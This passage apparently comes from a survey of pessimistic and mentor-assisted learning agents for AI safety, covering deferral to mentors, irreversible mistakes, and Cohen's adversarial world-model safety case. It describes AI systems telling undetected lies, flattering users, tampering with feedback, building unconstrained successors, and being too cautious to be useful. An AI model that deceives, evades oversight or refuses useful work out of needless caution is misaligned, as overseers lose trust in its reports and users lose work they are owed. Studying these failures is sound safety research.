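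The measure needs no list of dangers, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous moments from harmless ones. Step 1,048,576 is easy to pick out because it is a power of two, so a sufficiently cautious agent would hand control to the mentor at that step for no good reason. The rule that stops the agent from causing a new disaster may also stop it from achieving a new good outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has.

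A manageable L covers only simple events. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L required, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe, about as much as a dozen letters of text, needs an L of at least 10³⁰ even if C is zero. Doubling L also means the performance limit takes about 64 times as many steps to become informative. The restriction to simple events may be less damaging than it looks, since a complicated disaster may have to begin with a simple new step, such as the agent's first connection to an outside computer. The agent would hand over to the mentor at that step if L were large enough, but it might not do so before a disaster made up entirely of familiar steps.

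The mentors also have to be safe, even in situations they would never have got into on their own. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

No computer can run the agent exactly, because the agent considers every environment that a program could describe. Cohen and Hutter's version can use a smaller set of world-models, but is practical only when that set is very simple. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) presents a faster way to estimate uncertainty in Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model, but much more work would be needed to run either agent in the real world.

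### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Both performance guarantees compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from wherever the agent is now. An agent in an inescapable trap would still satisfy them, because the mentor could do no better from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) instead compares the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who started where the agent did. A permanent mistake then counts against the agent for as long as it runs.

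The agent needs help because it may face a choice between two unlabelled actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can guarantee the right choice without further information, and it cannot try both.

Their agent has a default action for each situation. It takes that action if the mentor did the same in a close enough situation, and otherwise it asks the mentor. This works only if advice carries over between similar situations. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, so a doctor's advice about one should be nearly right for the other.

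Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of requests grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both therefore become a vanishing share of T, but the decline is slow when n is large. Ignoring constants, the agent would ask on about 3% of the first million steps if n = 1, and on about 53% if n = 10. Data collected beforehand might reduce this, since the agent currently starts with no knowledge and learns only from the mentor's answers.

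Unlike the ideal agents, this one has a concrete algorithm, although one step requires a lot of computation. It also needs a perfect test of whether a situation is familiar, which nobody has. Because it never observes rewards, it cannot discover that the mentor's choices could be improved. Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can surpass its mentor, but only if the number of states is finite and the mentor sometimes takes the best action.

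### Training against an adversary

Cohen proposes a way to approximate pessimism with ordinary machine learning in the post *Safety cases for Pessimism*. The scheme has three parts:

1. The agent acts in the real world and collects data.
2. An adversary learns a world-model that must fit the data nearly as well as the best available model. Within that limit, it makes the agent's rewards as low as it can.
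3. The agent trains inside the adversary's world-model, then returns to the real world and collects more data.

The more leeway the adversary has to fit the data badly, the more pessimistic the agent becomes.

Cohen uses this scheme to outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system won't do some particular harm. For example, suppose the training data contain many lies, all of which received the lowest reward. The data fit both a world where only detected lies are punished and one where every lie is. The adversary selects the second world because it gives lower rewards. In that world, the agent can try subtle lies that no person would detect, and it gets punished for them.

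This addresses Byrnes's worry that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. In the adversary's world every lie is caught, so the agent loses reward even for a lie that would have gained it reward in the real world. The same argument applies to tampering with feedback.

People don't notice every lie, so the argument's weak point is Cohen's view that it is easy to supply examples in which lying always gets the minimum reward. If some lies in the data earned high rewards, as flattery did when ChatGPT's users clicked thumbs-up, a world-model in which every lie is punished no longer fits the data. The adversary can then use that world-model only if it has enough leeway to ignore those cases. For the argument to hold, the adversary must also find this world-model and recognise lies more subtle than any in the data. The post reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether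 a trained adversary would do this.

Cohen applies the same idea to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. In their example, cameras monitor a diamond, and a thief might fool anyone watching the video. A network trained on people's labels might learn to report either whether the diamond is there or only what a person watching would say. Cohen suggests training many such networks and raising the alarm if any of them reports a theft. This works if at least one has learned to report the truth, though the others could cause false alarms.

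An adversary with enough leeway could find something wrong with every action. Cohen's example is a world where God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. More data showing that ordinary actions turn out well would rule out many such worlds, and a preference for simple world-models would rule out others. Cohen adds that if pessimism still left the agent too cautious to be useful, the failure would be graceful rather than catastrophic.

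Another suggestion is to make the agent pessimistic about a few questions, such as whether it is lying, and neutral about everything else. That would make it much more useful, but somebody would again have to list the dangers in advance.
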